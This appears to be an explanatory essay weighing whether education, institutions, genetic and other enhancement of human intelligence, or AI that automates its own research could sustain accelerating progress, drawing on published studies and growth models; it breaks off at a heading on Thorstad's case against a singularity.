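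Schooling is the best-supported way to raise IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people. Their sources were studies that could separate the effect of school from the tendency of cleverer children to stay in school longer, for example by comparing people before and after a change in the law. An extra year of education added between 1 and 5 IQ points, depending on the type of study. Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway (2012) estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year from a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine.

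It's less clear that school improves thinking in general. When Ritchie and two colleagues (2015) followed a group of Scottish people from age 11 to 70, more education was associated with better performance on particular tests but not with higher general intelligence. Specific skills are still useful to a scientist, but years of schooling can't increase forever.

Test scores and years of schooling rose during most of the period when growth per American researcher fell 41-fold. These gains may have prevented an even larger fall, but they were not nearly enough to stop it.

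### Could better institutions make up the difference?

Institutions can get more out of the people who already exist. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) reports that the share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 per cent in 1960 to 62 per cent in 2010. It estimates that opening occupations to women and black people accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in output per person over those fifty years. The low output of Mathematical Olympiad contestants from poorer countries suggests that much of the world has yet to make similar gains.

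Many more people could also be employed as researchers. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 860. If Bloom and colleagues' figure holds, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. A tenfold increase in the number of researchers would therefore sustain steady growth for about 43 years, and a hundredfold increase for about 86. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers would have to rise faster than this, and it could never exceed the number of people.

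Better research methods have no such obvious ceiling. A good funding system or a better way of sharing results could double what each researcher achieves without adding researchers. But a single reform of this kind raises the constant k in the growth equation, not the exponent p. If p is below 1, growth jumps and then starts to slow again from a higher level. Institutions could produce a singularity only if they kept improving and each improvement made the next one easier to find by enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of everything else.

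Nothing in the last century looks like such an acceleration. Since the 1930s scientists have gained large public funding agencies, electronic computers and the internet, yet research productivity has fallen. Yudkowsky suspects that other changes, such as growing bureaucracy, cancelled out much of the benefit. If he is right, reform could recover much of the lost progress, but that would be another one-off gain.

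Better institutions could therefore probably make up for the missing population growth for some decades, which may be long enough for people to invent almost anything they are capable of inventing, including better minds. There is little reason to think institutions could do so indefinitely, and even less to think they could make progress accelerate without limit. AI systems that do research could restart Kremer's loop. Chan and colleagues expect better AI to expand the research workforce much as better farming once expanded the population, but most of the new researchers would be engineered minds.

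## How far and how fast human intelligence can be raised

If falling birth rates leave too few capable people for cultural progress, one option is to make each person more intelligent. Drugs can do this within hours, but only slightly. Genetic methods might do much more, though only for people not yet born.

### Choosing among embryos

To build a polygenic score for IQ, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at places where people commonly differ by a single letter. For each place, they estimate how much better or worse people with one version do on cognitive tests. The score adds up these small effects. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, so a laboratory can take a few cells from each, calculate the scores and tell the couple which embryo has the highest.

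The expected gain takes three steps to work out:

1. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. If a score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, then predicted IQ has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² across the population.
2. Embryos from the same couple differ less than strangers do. About half of the genetic variance in a population lies between families and half within them, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2).
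3. The best of n random draws from a normal curve lies on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean. E(n) is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

Multiplying these together gives:

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the standard deviation among the embryos is 3.35 points, so the gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points. This is the expected advantage over choosing one of the couple's embryos at random.

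| Share of IQ variance predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the gain than the one before. Using ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five. A better polygenic score helps more, since quadrupling its R² doubles the gain, but this also has a limit. Gwern Branwen's online analysis *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variance in present IQ scores, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points.

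The formula assumes that the effects of genes add up, that people don't choose partners who resemble them genetically, that every embryo could become a baby, and that the couple cares only about IQ. Dropping any of these assumptions usually lowers the gain. If only five of ten embryos could survive to birth, the couple is choosing the best of five, and the gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. If they weight IQ and an unrelated trait equally, they get about 71 per cent of the full gain in each. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that the scores work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, and that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to higher risks of autism and anorexia.

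The lab's paper, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), was the first to test such a formula against real genomes. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues took genetic data from 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as imaginary parents, and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 couples. The best polygenic score for IQ at the time predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance. Choosing the embryo with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, close to what the formula gives. The gain for individual couples ranged from about 1 to 7 points.

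These are gains in *predicted* IQ, and a child's actual IQ can be very different. Karavani and colleagues give an example with average parents, ten embryos and a much better score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ. The chosen child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 per cent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them, although the height score was far more accurate than any IQ score then available.

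### Do the scores work between siblings?

The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. Parents provide both genes and a home, so a variant that makes parents more likely to fill the house with books will seem to raise their children's IQ even if it does nothing for the children directly. All the embryos of one couple would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction is useless for choosing between them. Siblings provide a good test because the genetic differences between them are almost entirely random, as King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains.

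*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, a study of British twins by Lin, Procopio and colleagues, found that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. The share was much smaller for height and body weight. If a score explains half as much variance between siblings, the 5.2 points in the worked example fall to about 3.6.

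Companies that sell embryo selection now check their scores on siblings and report better results. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes one such company, Herasight, which claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, depending on the number of embryos. The difference in results could partly reflect different scores and tests, since a score built to predict years of schooling picks up more of the family's circumstances than one built to predict reasoning.

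### Where the 14 points come from

In September 2026 Kian Sadeghi, founder of the American company Nucleus Genomics, announced that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The number comes from the company's white paper, which Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) describes. It is the expected gap, 14.3 points, between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. A couple who didn't test would on average get an embryo in the middle. The white paper puts the advantage over an average embryo at half the gap, or about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

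The white paper also reports that the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting 0.19 into the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is correct and its claim depends on whether the 19 per cent figure is accurate. That figure is over four times the one available in 2019, which is why the gain has roughly doubled.

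Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. IQ was measured with a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning that takes a couple of minutes. People's results on such a short test vary from day to day, so Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards to estimate how well the score predicts the stable ability behind the test. When Chloe Fawns-Ritchie and Ian Deary (2020) gave the test to the same people twice, the two sets of results correlated at only about 0.6. With that reliability, 19 per cent of the variance in stable ability corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variance in test results. The adjustment is reasonable, because genes affect the stable ability and not the day-to-day variation in results. But it assumes that the test measures general intelligence and not just skill at that kind of question.

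Nobody has measured any of this in children whose parents chose them by IQ score. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* makes the same point, and MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) notes that the company's online calculator shows the gap between the two extremes. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus change its claims for an earlier service, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated the accuracy of its predictions for IQ, height, eye colour and disease, and objected in particular to the suggestion that the service could pick out the most intelligent embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. A height score that explained 24 per cent of the variance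 found the tallest child in only a quarter of large families, so an IQ score that explains 19 per cent would probably do no better.

Nucleus also says its score now captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability. If so, a perfect score based on common variants would increase the gain from 7 points to only about 9, the same ceiling Branwen calculated. Rare variants could add something, but one round of embryo selection already achieves most of its possible gain. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical review on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, likewise concludes that selection is of limited use for traits like height and IQ, though it may be more useful for avoiding some diseases.

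City News Service's *Super babies?* reports an estimate that only hundreds of children had been born after this kind of screening by 2025. The oldest were then about five and will turn 25 in the mid-2040s. The same article puts the price of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000, though CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* mentions a patient who paid about $10,000.

Wider use would only modestly increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people. About 2.6 per cent of American babies now come from IVF. If all of them gained 5 IQ points, the number of people in their generation with IQs above 145 would rise by only about 5 per cent. A 5-point rise across the whole population would triple that number, but nearly every couple would have to use IVF.

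### Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm

One round of selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two people happen to produce. Several rounds could go much further. Scientists would turn skin or blood cells into stem cells, grow eggs and sperm from them, make embryos, and choose the best. They would then take stem cells from the chosen embryo, grow new eggs and sperm, and cross these with the best from another line. Each round would take months instead of the roughly twenty-five years of a human generation, because only the last embryo would become a person.

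In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points, assuming a much better genetic score than anyone has. Five rounds of selection would gain at most 65 points and ten rounds at most 130. With a score that explains 10% of the variance in intelligence (an R² of 0.10), the same arithmetic gives no more than 26 points for five rounds. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The score would also become less accurate, because most variants in it are only markers that people usually inherit together with the gene that matters, and each round of reproduction separates a few more of these pairs.

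In one faster version of the same idea, scientists would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles the chromosomes and halves their number, then fuse the best of the resulting cells and repeat. In another, they would assemble a genome from the best available copy of each chromosome. The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* relies on methods like these for its hoped-for gain of 50 points.

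No method of making eggs or sperm in the laboratory works in humans yet. In 2016 a Japanese team including Katsuhiko Hayashi grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory and got healthy pups from them, though only a few per cent of the embryos survived. Doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and got the resulting eggs to discard about half their chromosomes. They made 82 eggs, but fewer than one in ten of those they fertilised developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. That year Hayashi told the Guardian that usable human eggs and sperm from the laboratory were about seven years away. Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, is trying to make eggs from blood cells.

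Repeated selection would require more than reliable lab-grown eggs. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that switch certain genes on or off depending on which parent the genes came from, and cells that spend a long time in a dish tend to lose these marks. A child with the wrong marks could have a serious developmental disorder however good its genes were. Several rounds of selection would give these errors more chances to build up.

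The couple who supplied the original cells would also be more like the child's great-great-grandparents than its parents. Many people who would accept embryo selection might not want this.

### Editing many genes at once

Editing could produce combinations that selection would take many rounds to reach, but raising intelligence this way would mean changing many genes. Cornelius Rietveld and colleagues (2014) found three common variants associated with higher cognitive performance, each worth about 0.3 IQ points per copy. Most known variants have smaller effects, but even if every edit had an effect that large, a gain of 15 points would require fifty successful edits. If each edit works 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all fifty work in one embryo is about 8 per cent.

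Gene editing also requires knowing exactly which letter of DNA matters, because changing only a marker near the useful gene has no important effect. Embryo selection can rely on the marker, since an embryo that inherits it usually inherits the useful gene too.

In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported an advance in the accuracy of editing human embryos. When Egli tried ordinary CRISPR editing on embryos in 2020, it cut both strands of the DNA, and some embryos lost long stretches of it or a whole chromosome. The new work used base editing, which changes single letters without cutting the DNA in two. According to the magazine Reason, the team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control the production of fetal haemoglobin. The edits worked without the earlier damage, but many embryos were mosaics, with the change in only some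 cells. A mosaic embryo is a problem for any treatment and is hard to test, because the few cells a laboratory removes may not match the rest.

Egli said that nobody would be using the method in clinics tomorrow. The team edited two sites and did not transfer any of the embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, who called the study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Nucleus, which sells IQ predictions, supported the research, so at least one such company is interested in editing too. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a competitor, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

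Investors began funding embryo-editing start-ups in 2025. Preventive raised about $30 million to find out whether heritable editing could be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics set out to correct mutations that cause inherited diseases. Both targeted conditions that depend on one gene, where editing makes most sense. American rules effectively forbid trials that would lead to a pregnancy. The companies' work could still bring enhancement closer, because correcting one gene safely is the first step towards changing fifty.

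### Drugs

The drugs that healthy people most often take to think better are modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and the stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined the results of placebo-controlled trials that gave single doses to healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with the largest effects on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no significant effect. The improvements would equal about 3 and 2 points on an IQ scale, but they wear off within a day. The trials also tested narrow skills, such as remembering a list of words, and nobody has shown that either drug raises general intelligence.

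Results on harder tasks are less favourable. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, then asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a bag's weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves, but their choices were less systematic and their solutions slightly worse. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. If researchers respond the same way, stimulants could make the best of them less productive.

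In a trial by Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017), 39 chess players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before a series of 15-minute games against a computer. All three drugs made them think longer about their moves, so they lost more games by running out of time, and overall they did no better than on the placebo. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. Scientists rarely work under such strict time limits, so these two drugs may help research more than the overall result suggests. Still, the drugs seem to change how long people persist at a problem more than how well they understand it.

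Drugs are unlikely to produce a runaway effect. Present drugs mostly adjust signals that the brain already regulates, and larger doses bring side effects instead of larger gains. Someone might still discover a drug that works far better.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from neurons, usually through small electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates them into cursor movements or words. The best results so far come from people who have lost the ability to move or speak. In a trial by Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024), a man with the paralysing disease ALS had 256 electrodes placed in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a computer displayed the words and read them out in a copy of his old voice. The system identified 97.5 per cent of the words correctly from a vocabulary of 125,000. He went on using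 it at home, where he communicated at about 56 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, puts 1,024 electrodes in the area of the brain that controls movement. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on squares in a grid, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. By January 2026, Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials, who used their implants for activities such as browsing the internet, playing games and designing objects on a computer.

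These devices restore an ability to paralysed people that others already have, which is a great achievement but not an enhancement. Going further may be difficult because people act on information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act on about 10 bits per second when typing, speaking or playing a video game, while their senses take in about a billion. A fast typist produces about ten letters a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the surrounding letters make it easy to guess. By the same measure, 56 words a minute is about 5 bits per second. If the limit is how quickly the brain can decide what to do next, most of the capacity of a faster connection to a computer would go unused.

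Improving processes inside the brain might get around this limit. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. They recorded the pattern of activity when a patient remembered a picture, then played similar patterns back through the electrodes during later tests. Memory improved by about 35 per cent. But the study had only a few patients, many people with this kind of epilepsy already have poor memories, and no one has tried the method in healthy people.

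The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raises two further problems. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and that damage would be intolerable with the million or more connections that might make a large difference. Programmers also don't know what signals a computer should send back to help someone think, because no one can read the brain's own code. Connecting the brain to more brain tissue avoids the second problem, since neurons can learn to use one another's signals, but it makes the surgery more dangerous.

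### Copying a brain

Emulating a brain first requires microscope images detailed enough to map its neurons and connections, and this work is going well. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing over 500 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron is connected to with what it does.

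A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. When Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so images of it at the same resolution would take up well over a billion terabytes.

Simulation is harder to judge, because a program can have as many neurons as a brain without behaving like one. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly map into a simple working model. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed also became active. The model correctly predicted the results of many experiments on real flies, even though all its neurons followed the same basic rules. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated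 an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The wiring came from statistics about mouse brains in general, so the simulation wasn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex and had none of a mouse's memories.

Much may still be missing from scientists' understanding of the brain, as research on the worm *C. elegans* suggests. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, including how it learns. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but gives little information about how strong the connections are or how experience changes them. According to Benson-Tilsen's overview, scientists also understand what happens in a neuron within a second much better than they understand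 changes that take more than about five seconds, and thinking and learning need both.

An inaccurate emulation might be intelligent but have different values from the person it was meant to copy. The overview expects this to be a particular danger because the deeper parts of the brain, which have most to do with values, are more varied in structure and so harder to model. Emulation offers the largest possible gain of any human route because software is easy to copy and speed up, but its arrival date is also the most uncertain.

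### Thinking with computers

People can already achieve more by working with AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better, because people overruled it when it was right or trusted it when it was wrong.

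The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. That probably makes the result more worrying for intelligence amplification, because AI is now the stronger partner on more tasks. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions.

Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only the usual reference works scored 74 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors may have gained so little from using GPT-4 because nobody had trained them to use it.

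Other trials found larger benefits. When Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants, those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent better. But on a task chosen because the AI was likely to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The weaker half of the consultants gained more than the stronger half. If that holds in science, such tools would help average researchers more than exceptional ones.

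Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first public match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner. The teams' advantage did not last. Correspondence players may still use computers, and nearly all top-level games are now draws. The human partner was useful for perhaps fifteen years after computers overtook the world champion. In other fields the period could be shorter, because AI now improves faster than chess programs did, or longer, because few fields are as easy to measure as chess.

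Working with AI doesn't necessarily make people cleverer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils either a standard chatbot, a version designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI while they practised mathematics. Pupils with the standard chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they later took an exam without it. The version that gave hints avoided most of this harm but didn't improve exam results.

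People can learn from AI by studying what it does, though. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had hardly changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo beat the best human players in 2016, and they began to try more new moves. This was cultural progress in which people learned from a machine, and it made them better at Go, but not as good as the programs they studied.

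### The methods compared

The last column is the number of years until a method could affect research. For the genetic methods, this includes about 25 years for a child to grow up and train. The times for methods that don't yet exist are guesses.

| Method | Demonstrated gain | Speculative gain | Years to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None measured in children; models predict 2.5 to 7 IQ points | About 9 points from the best of ten embryos | About 25 |
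| Repeated selection | None in humans | 50 points or more | At least 30 to 35 |
| Multi-gene editing | None; a few sites edited in embryos | Tens of points | At least 30 to 40 |
| Drugs | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on some tests, for a few hours | Little more without a new kind of drug | Less than a day |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Speech at about 56 words a minute for a paralysed man; better memory in a few epilepsy patients | Unknown, and probably needs over a million connections | Decades for healthy people |
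| Brain emulation | None in humans; a simple working model of a fly's brain | No clear limit | Unknown, probably decades without help from advanced AI |
| Working with AI | 0.64 standard deviations over people alone | Up to the level of the AI, with people adding less as it improves | Immediate |

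## Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI is speeding up AI research, though probably not yet enough to sustain the acceleration without more and more computers and staff. If it reaches that point, AI could far surpass human ability before the first children selected as embryos grow up.

### The software loop

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again. If this loop compressed years of progress into months through better software alone, it would be a software-driven intelligence explosion. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and code. Software matters most in the short run because developers can use an improved system for research immediately, whereas factories need time to produce better chips.

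AI already speeds up its own development in small ways. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. Other technologies have also helped to improve themselves. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. AI may be different because it could take over nearly all of the work of improving itself, so that each advance would speed up the whole process.

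If AI became as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, but only by using all its computing power for research and none to serve customers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the number of tokens (words or parts of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, about 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 that AI models used on tasks lasting up to eight hours in one set of research tests. Chan and colleagues allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million.

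### When the loop accelerates

Jones's equation for the growth of technology also works for AI software:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is now the quality of the software and L is the amount of research labour. As before, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 62 per cent faster.

The condition for acceleration follows in four steps:

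1. Once AI does all the research, labour equals computing power times the efficiency with which AI uses it, or L = C × A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers.
2. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).
3. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).
4. The growth rate therefore rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Writing r for λ/β, the returns to research effort, the condition is that r exceeds 1.

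Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, called p here, which equals 1 + λ − β in this model. The two conditions agree, because p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but the values of r and p differ. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, r is 1.5 and p is 1.3.

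Ord also points out that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of researchers who never become more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion". He treats it as a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but the bound holds only if the rest of the equation is right.

### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in three branches of AI as a stand-in for research labour, and compared its growth with how quickly software became more efficient, needing less computing power for the same result. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold.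 The range was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly AI would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three branches, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent data suggest, AI progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

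The timing depends heavily on the model. In the same calculation, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, so software would become infinitely good less than two months after reaching ten times today's pace. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though some of their effort would be duplicated. Ho and Whitfill admit this and hope that the ratio of the two exponents is more reliable than either alone. With the same ratio and λ set to 1, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months.

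The data are weak too. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other branches, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Jones designed the equation for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run.

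Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without relying on papers. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing about 3.7-fold, while language models became roughly three times as efficient each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research costs, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Counting research effort differently is therefore enough to change the answer.

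### Computing power for experiments

Even an r well above 1 would not be enough if extra researchers needed extra computers. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which extra labour always helps, but helps less when computing stays fixed. This cuts r by about two-thirds, lowering their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues discuss the problem but leave this correction out of their calculation.

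Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so how the companies changed their mix of the two suggests how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu used this to estimate a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, more researchers can compensate for limited computing, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, limited computing eventually holds back progress no matter how many researchers are added.

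Their first model gave 2.58. The second, which assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. In that case, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became *easier* to find as AI improved. If that were true, human researchers could have started an explosion without any help from AI.

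These data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs used 10 per cent of research and development computing and experiments used 90 per cent. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

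*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that better algorithms have made experiments cheaper, which could speed up research. This doesn't help if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, because better algorithms make both cheaper in the same proportion. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results at full size. If a test a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand for the price of one full-size test. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so a small test could easily have understated its value.

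Software progress might still accelerate a great deal despite a shortage of computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses one standard formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, with no extra computers, would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find.

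### Hard tasks, long training runs and data

AI may be unable to do some research tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If AI then takes over nine-tenths of the remaining human work, the limit rises to 100 times. How much AI can speed up research therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks.

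*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. In the model, hard tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The model also allows other fields of research to improve and higher output to pay for more research. This is more realistic than holding computing fixed, because AI companies buy more chips as they earn more. However, nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation.

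Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of the process much faster than others. Suppose that two stages of training each use half the computing. If AI eliminates nearly all the computing needed for one stage, the total falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other stage. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at best become twice as fast. AI progress might therefore come in what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts".

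The main training run for a new model can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers does not shorten it. To save time, developers could use more efficient training methods or keep improving an existing model after its main run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time this would save. On Ord's analysis, the loop of AI speeding up AI research can't produce infinite growth unless its cycles shorten rapidly.

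Data could also limit progress, because by one estimate text from the internet won't support even the present rate after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by training models on their own successful attempts. The same approach suits AI research, because a system can change a training program and soon test whether the change helped. It suits biology less well, because tests there are slow and expensive.

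AI could therefore improve rapidly at AI research and much more slowly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues show that "narrow" abilities, which feed back into AI research, could accelerate without "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Such AI would fit Good's picture of machines that design better machines, but medicine, industry and politics might keep changing at about the same speed as before, which is not what most people mean by a singularity.

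### Thorstad's case against a singularity

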